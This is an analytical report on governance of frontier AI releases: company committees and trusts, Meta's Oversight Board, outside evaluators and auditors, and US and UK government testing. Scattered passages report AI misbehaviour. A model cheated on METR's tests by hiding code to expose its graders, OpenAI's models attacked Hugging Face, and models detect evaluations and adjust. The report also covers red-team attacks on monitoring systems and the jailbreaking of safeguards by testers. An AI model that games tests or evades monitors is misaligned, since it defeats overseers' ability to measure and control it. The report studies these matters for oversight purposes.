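OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is different because public officials have written its powers into an agreement. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed the change subject to conditions.

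Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate contract gives it the right to approve the company's safety decisions. On these decisions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' returns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings. Fortune (2025) noted that the memorandum named only Kolter and the attorney general, Rob Bonta.

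The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held a model up on many other occasions. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a review by advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring, treats this testimony as encouraging. No other AI company's review body appears to have a comparable record. But the public learned of the delays only because of the lawsuit, and still does not know why the committee asked for them or how long they lasted.

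Someone outside OpenAI can also enforce the agreement. California's attorney general is an elected official and a party to the memorandum, disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. This binds OpenAI much more firmly than a company policy would, but it leaves gaps. OpenAI's nonprofit must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly require his consent. OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security". One observer quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement so that it could sell shares to the public at a good price.

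If the company ignored the committee, the nonprofit would be the natural party to complain, but nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. As of September 2026, a month before the deadline, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director not on the company's board. OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, and Not For Private Gain points out that each runs a significant OpenAI customer.

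The committee may also know too little. Its members work part-time, and the advocacy groups found no public evidence that it has its own staff, although the company must supply the nonprofit with reasonable resources free of charge. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI says little about the committee. The attack on Hugging Face gives more cause for concern, because OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. A committee that depends on the company for information could not have known sooner. OpenAI later had the committee oversee the investigation. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a firm, might give such a committee another source of information.

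### A trust that chooses the directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can influence releases indirectly, through the company's board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic published in 2023, describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors, eventually a majority of the board. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms, and the trustees elect their successors. The theory is that directors who owe their seats to the trust will weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'.

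To stop a release that the chief executive wanted, the trustees would normally have to persuade the directors to overrule him, or replace the directors with people who would. This might work against a plan the company had discussed for months, but it would be a clumsy way to stop a release due within days.

The company's scaling policy requires the trust's approval for a release when the case for going ahead rests largely on rivals' risks. This is the trust's only direct say over releases. Under version 3.4, the trustees can also demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But the board can remove these powers by rewriting the policy.

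*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. Anthropic's published documents support the claim that it can stop decisions only in the limited ways just described, and there is no public record of the trust stopping a release.

Even the trust's control of the board has been weaker than it looks. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats in early October 2026, but one of the four was vacant. That left the trust without a majority of votes, because it had chosen three directors and shareholders had chosen three, with the chief executive breaking ties.

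It is also unclear how easily others could dismantle the trust. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that the agreement would make it obvious that the trust had no real power. Outsiders cannot rule this out, though a company that wanted a powerless trust would have had little reason to let it choose most of the board.

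*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and that several of its suppliers bought some. Under Anthropic's pre-sale filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps its right to elect a majority of directors, and the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

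New investors therefore cannot easily push the trust aside, but the founders may be able to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the trust protects the company's mission fairly well against outside shareholders but much less well against the people who decide on releases. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They would need a good deal of technical help to dispute a risk report.

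### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2023 the only company ethics board with binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which had no role in AI releases. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove content from Facebook and Instagram or leave it up. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can bring a case, and Meta can refer one. The board picks a small number of cases, and for each one a panel of members writes a decision explaining its reasons, which the board publishes.

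Meta must carry out the board's ruling on the post in question. The board usually adds recommendations about the company's rules, which Meta must answer in public but may reject. The board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook after the attack on the US Capitol. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension but objected that Meta's rules did not provide for an indefinite one. It left the length of the penalty to Meta but required the company to choose one and justify it within six months. Meta chose two years.

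Meta funds the board through a trust, whose trustees it appoints, and the trust funds a company that contracts with the board's members. Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. This arrangement stops Meta from docking a member's pay over an unwelcome ruling, but it does not oblige Meta to keep funding the trust.

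Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has made more than 200 decisions, which bound Meta, and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta adopted roughly 75% in whole or in part. Both are members of the board, and the percentage is the board's own count, which probably includes some changes that Meta would have made anyway. Even so, a company that published its reasons for rejecting a quarter of its critics' proposals would be more open than most AI developers are about their releases.

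Yoshino and Lemos want AI firms to set up similar bodies. They argue that legislation is necessary, but that by the time legislators have dealt with one generation of technology, companies have moved on to the next, and that a board can act faster. The board would need members from around the world, and the company must be unable to withdraw its funding, dismiss its members without cause, or rewrite its standards for the company's own convenience. The board would publish its reasoning, and the company would have to respond. Yoshino and Lemos find Anthropic's trust innovative but object that it works in "near-total opacity".

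Another insider is more critical. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the board agrees that it offers AI firms a model but concedes that Meta picked many of the first members, including the writer, and is still the only contributor to the trust. The writer proposes an industry-wide fund so that no board depends on the single company it oversees.

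Outside critics, including a rival group of academics and activists who called themselves the Real Facebook Oversight Board, have objected mainly to how little the board controls. It can restore a post but cannot order changes to the ranking system that determines who sees it, or to the business model behind that system. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board, which had no power to block these changes, later complained that Meta had made them hastily and outside its regular procedure. Deciding to release a frontier model is much more like making such changes than ruling on a single post.

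A common complaint about Meta's Oversight Board is that it issues only a few dozen rulings a year, while people post billions of items on Meta's platforms every day. This matters less for AI, because a frontier developer makes only a handful of major releases a year and a board could review every one. Timing is a bigger problem. The Oversight Board does most of its work after Meta has acted, which is tolerable because Meta can restore a post the day after it loses a case. A board for open-weight releases would have to rule before the release, because the developer can't recall the weights afterward.

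Meta also loses almost nothing by restoring a post, whereas a three-month delay to a flagship model could lose a developer billions of dollars and its lead over a rival. Meta's compliance in 200 cases is therefore weak evidence that an AI firm would comply when it badly wanted to release a model. The Oversight Board can also draw on international human rights law, which governments had already accepted. There is no comparable body of rules on how much catastrophic risk a company may impose on the public, so an AI board would have to decide much of that itself, and people who disagreed could fairly ask who had authorised it to. These are not reasons to reject such a board, but the contract would have to be much stricter than Meta's.

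### Two boards that reviewed research

Scientists have faced decisions that more closely resemble an open-weight release, and two of their review boards had a marked effect even though neither could give orders.

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on how the bird flu virus H5N1 might come to spread between mammals. Nobody can recall a paper once a journal has published it. The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of mostly outside experts. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work.

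The board could not order this, but the journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication after a further delay. At the end of March the board changed its view after considering revised papers and new information. It voted unanimously to support publishing one paper and twelve to six to support publishing the other. Both appeared in full within three months.

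The board had influence because the US government had helped fund the research and the editors of two leading journals did not want to publish against a biosecurity warning. The Dutch government also used the law, requiring the head of the Dutch team to obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad. An AI developer that puts weights on its own website does not need a government grant or a journal's agreement.

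The board's reversal is harder to judge. It had new evidence, and no one had found a workable scheme for restricted sharing. But Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. Either way, the delay kept both options open while people argued.

The second case is SCoPEx, a Harvard project to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The researchers planned a balloon flight from northern Sweden in June 2021 to test their equipment. The flight would have released no particles and done no lasting physical harm, but opponents feared it would be the first step towards a technology that could alter the climate for everyone.

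Harvard had appointed an independent advisory committee for the project. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of the region, and several Swedish environmental groups wrote to object that nobody had consulted them. At the end of March the committee recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had talked with people in Sweden. Harvard's team accepted the advice. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

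The committee had only the authority that Harvard gave it, and its advice may not have been decisive, because the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, also withdrew at about that time. The advice mattered partly because the researchers had promised to submit to independent review and would have looked foolish if they ignored it. The objectors mattered at least as much. They learned of the flight months in advance, they had a committee and a launch company to write to, and the committee treated their complaint as a reason to wait. Of all these bodies, the committee came closest to letting the people affected by a decision challenge it beforehand. A developer could similarly announce an open-weight release some months ahead and ask its board to hear objections before advising, without giving up any legal power.

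## What do outside evaluators and auditors change?

A part-time committee relies on what other people tell it about a model, and those people usually work for the developer. Outside evaluators offer a second source. They test models or check developers' safety claims, but don't decide on release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses risks from models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apollo Research looks for models that scheme against their developers, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies how models behave. These evaluators are not part of government, though government testers do some of the same work.

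Testing a model shows what it can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it can find a software flaw without help. An audit examines the firm, and might check whether it keeps its own rules or whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. Neither determines whether the firm should release the model. An evaluator could establish that a model falls below OpenAI's Critical threshold, and that OpenAI followed its framework exactly, without judging whether the threshold is in the right place or whether people in Jakarta should bear the remaining risk.

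### From access to publication

OpenAI writes that it has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the working notes it writes before answering) and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is roughly how many hours a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, it hid code in a preliminary submission to reveal the tests that would grade it. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded those attempts,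 with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for that last estimate. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

It nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. The two organisations informally understood that this review was meant to catch confidential material. METR reports that it didn't change any conclusions because of the review, but OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers that its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

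An earlier review concerned an irreversible release. In 2025 OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, but first wanted to know whether an attacker could push it past the High threshold by retraining it for biological or cyber misuse. Its researchers tried their method on another model, o4-mini, and asked outsiders, including METR (2025), to criticise the method and the early results.

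OpenAI would consider suggestions for better tests only if they concerned catastrophic risk and its staff could carry them out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions, and OpenAI reported adopting nine when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. For example, it retrained the model on laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors, because METR wanted the training to resemble an important biology test more closely. When METR asked what results would lead OpenAI to rate a model High, OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. OpenAI also had METR delete a reference to differences between the published research and an unpublished draft.

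METR's review probably improved OpenAI's evidence, but METR did not consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI later published them, and METR's name in the model's documentation did not mean that METR had approved the release.

### Evaluators inside the firms

Tests on a finished model can come too late. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught an incident like this. Models can also recognise a test and change their behaviour, and some risks depend on how a firm supervises its models. Apollo proposes giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

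In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access to internal material, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to account publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, since some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, it shows the material to evaluators, who publish reasoned conclusions. In October, six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them.

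OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It agreed a separate scope with each of four organisations. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that studies how models work internally. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Employee-like access; no veto over reports; narrow redactions |
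| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI may redact evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
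| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot with Transluce as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI approves each evaluator and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

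Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency". It needs that right because it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but finds the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, and thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

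OpenAI's arrangement may be the more useful of the two in one respect, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take complaints about access there. But it cannot publish results on internal models, so the public will learn nothing from it about a model until OpenAI has released it.

### What has come of the work so far

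Transluce was not due to start until early December, so most of the record comes from METR. METR lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, tests of new models, and two exercises in which its staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in July, according to its *Scheming research*.

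In its longest published study of a single firm, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

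In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. The evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, which sounds broader than the narrow redactions it described in October. METR began the work in August, so the study may have been done under older terms.

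METR told the public something that Anthropic had not. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. It called a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a firm assessing itself would have had little reason to disclose.

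An earlier review by METR seems to have changed Anthropic's February risk report. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in its updated review.

These cases include better tests, a corrected impression and a revised report, but no firm in them cancelled or postponed a release because of an evaluator. OpenAI said it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own standards. Evaluators may still have prevented problems that outsiders never learned about, since a firm that expects outsiders to read its test results might quietly fix a model first.

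### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes turning such one-off arrangements into a profession. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information. They would examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. They would also examine how the firm makes decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the firm never releases it.

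Audits vary in how much they can establish, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers generally and level 2 soon for the leading ones. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no current audit could give the public that assurance.

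An audit can also go out of date within days, since firms keep changing their models. Under the proposal, findings would lapse automatically once their main assumptions stop holding. This works much better for a service, which the firm can still fix or withdraw, than for an open-weight release.

Auditors would need oversight too. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Some US bills propose licensed verification bodies, a related idea. Government approval would give auditors a better mandate than a firm's invitation does, though people in other countries would have no say in it.

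Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor whose fee comes from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The proposal would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise their terms so that companies cannot choose a lenient one, and impose a waiting period on people moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. METR and Transluce accept no payment from the firms for their embedded work, although the firms cover computing costs. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Evaluators that take no fee still depend on the firm for access.

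Several of the people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to do some of the auditing. That is a reason for some caution about its optimistic claims, although they also know best what current access lacks.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, raises a different doubt. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature. Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might escape human control, and companies' claims on the subject are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. This seems right for loss of control, but it applies less to simpler claims that an auditor could check now, such as whether several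 people must approve access to a model's weights.

### Does information give outsiders power?

Evaluators cannot stop a release, but their findings may help people who can. The November study of Anthropic reached the British House of Commons, where the chair of the committee on business and science wrote to the company on 27 November to ask why it had redacted so much. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the unredacted report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

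The report had real influence because it gave elected politicians something specific to ask about, but it did not give them the evidence. Cotra explains that when evaluators publish how they reached a conclusion, other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. If only the conclusion is published, the public has to trust an organisation the firm chose instead of the firm itself.

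Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks trust in METR would be misplaced. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to stand aside. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

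METR's conduct partly addresses this. It contradicted Anthropic about the warning threshold and told readers how much the company had removed. But it also agreed that the current risk was low, so the disagreement did Anthropic little harm. Nobody has yet seen how a firm treats an embedded evaluator who reports that the firm's flagship model is too dangerous to release. An evaluator that expects to lose access after such a report has a reason to soften it, and an evaluator that does lose access will know less about the next model. A legal right of entry would remove much of this pressure.

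Firms have honest reasons to limit access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a group that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. Publishing how a company trains its models could also speed up the race that worries the evaluators. These reasons justify keeping some evidence from the public, but they are weaker grounds for keeping it from a body such as OpenAI's committee, which could read it in confidence.

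There are also too few evaluators. Two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, carried out the three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring. METR has done embedded work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the public's view of two leading developers. Money will help, but Anthropic asks for evaluators with expertise in frontier models and no financial or operational dependence on the company. The people with the most expertise have often worked in the industry or live among people who work there. Strict rules on independence would further reduce the number of eligible evaluators, at least at first.

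More staff would not help if the models became more capable than the people evaluating them. Rost arranged six systems of oversight by how far the AI's abilities exceed the overseer's. COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending for American courts, is at one end. It predicts no better than untrained volunteers, and outsiders cannot inspect it for only one reason, which is that its formula is a trade secret, so disclosure would solve most of the problem. Frontier models are at the other end. They can detect an evaluation and adjust to it, and Rost argues that even full access to their weights and training records does not restore oversight.

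The study supports this only weakly. It relies on one person's ratings of six cases. The most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions, because frontier laboratories' commitments are voluntary, and Rost accepts that the sample cannot show whether capability or weak institutions cause the pattern. If weak institutions are the cause, better ones would help. One of the six cases, international nuclear inspection, is only an analogy and involves no AI. China is missing because Rost could not read the regulations in Chinese.

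METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol is more direct evidence, since its estimate of the model's ability changed more than twentyfold depending on how it treated cheating. Yet METR did catch the cheating, and an investigator who can't do a task can still notice that a model has read the hidden answers. METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it, and it thinks checking for that would be impossible without deep access to the company's internal systems.

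An honest evaluator may therefore have to report that it cannot tell whether a model is safe. If the model runs on the firm's own servers, the firm could respond by admitting users slowly and watching closely. If the firm plans to release the weights openly, the report would be a strong reason to wait. But under every arrangement described here, the evaluator could only publish the report, and the firm would decide whether to wait.

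## Does government testing before release make the decision a public one?

Whether government testing before release makes the decision a public one depends on what officials can do if they dislike a result, and on whether voters can find out enough to judge the officials. Government testers seem better placed than a private evaluator, which can publish its opinion that a model is dangerous and hope that somebody acts on it. Government testers can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons and attackers, and they work for politicians whom voters can remove. Their involvement may therefore make it seem that the firm is no longer deciding alone.

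### Forty evaluations and no veto

The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency known mainly for measurement and technical standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have let CAISI test their models before release since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers.

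According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers give CAISI access to their models before public release, often supplying versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers may also return to a model after its release. Specialists from other agencies take part through a task force, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

The tests concern national security. In 2025 the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Testing in classified settings helps because a government weapons scientist can recognise a correct answer that a private evaluator could not lawfully check. CAISI may well know more about these subjects than any of the outside evaluators.

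By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total may include tests done after release. NIST did not list the models, the findings or any changes firms made as a result, so it is unclear how often, if ever, CAISI caught a serious problem.

NIST does not describe any power for CAISI to stop or delay a release. It presents the agreements as a way to share information, encourage "voluntary product improvements" and keep the government informed about AI at home and abroad. A developer that receives poor test results can fix the model or release it as planned. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

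Without a government veto, the release decision still belongs to the firm. Some people think this is a strength. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that voluntary testing lets the government protect consumers without "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions". If a testing office cannot block a model, it cannot make release conditional on changes that flatter the government. This is a good reason to be careful about who gets a veto.

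CAISI's independence is also limited. The secretary of commerce sets its directives, and CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to fit them. The secretary has also made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government. CAISI therefore has to look for faults in firms' models while keeping the firms willing to share them. METR also depends on firms' willingness to share models, but it does not answer to a department whose job includes promoting American business.

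### Britain publishes more

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does similar work. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, when ministers shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security. It has no statutory right to see a model, so it tests what developers agree to hand over.

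In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published results for both. The report on Claude covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards, which the American testers got around in most cases. Readers learned a good deal from the report, but it appeared about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, too late for them to object. Neither institute gave an opinion on whether Anthropic should have released the model.

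The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 models. The testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined, but this was becoming harder. Getting past one model's safeguards against biological misuse took them about ten minutes, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours. Figures like these help legislators see where the technology is going, but are less useful for judging whether a particular release was wise.

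In November 2024 the responsible minister promised to make the institute more independent of government and to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill, so British testers had no more power over a release than American ones. They did publish more, and there is no sign that what they published about dangerous capabilities helped anyone to misuse them.

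### The order of 2 June, step by step

The White House began to want more than voluntary tests by CAISI in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. In May it was considering a formal review of all new models. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see each model first but not to block its release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), came out close to their position. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a procedure with five steps:

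1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects the government's secret networks, determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials first, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
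3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development falls into this category.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

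The section ends with a provision that nothing in it may serve as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model.

Under the order, the 30 days run only until the first trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. Many news reports describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. The White House had earlier considered 90 days, according to the legal news service Mondaq. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could leave gaps if it is too short to identify the risks, if major developers decline to take part, or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

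The order defines covered models narrowly. Its benchmark measures cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under the older agreements. People who think officials have misjudged a model cannot challenge the decision under the order, which includes the standard executive order clause that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

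The order's disclaimer about licensing pleased people who feared an FDA for AI. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that they overlooked the order's benchmark, which is meant to provide something a compulsory system would need: a reliable way to tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The administration could not lawfully have gone much further by itself. Just Security explains that mandatory licensing would require a statute, and the order does not invoke one.

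Others never believed that the procedure would be voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an approval system in disguise, noting that within weeks the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model from public access and that OpenAI had restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If that is right, officials can hold up a release under an order that disclaims that power. The rules they follow then matter a great deal, but the public had not seen them when the 60 days ended.

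### Rules that companies had to memorise

On Monday 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. Observers expected to read the framework because the order had classified only the benchmark. The official told reporters that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

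The next day officials presented the framework to invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Nobody was allowed to scan or photograph the document. A month later the companies were still relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

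Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they describe a covered model as closed-source, meaning the developer keeps the weights private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of which the framework clearly defines. One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling firms they would recognise a new frontier model when they made one.

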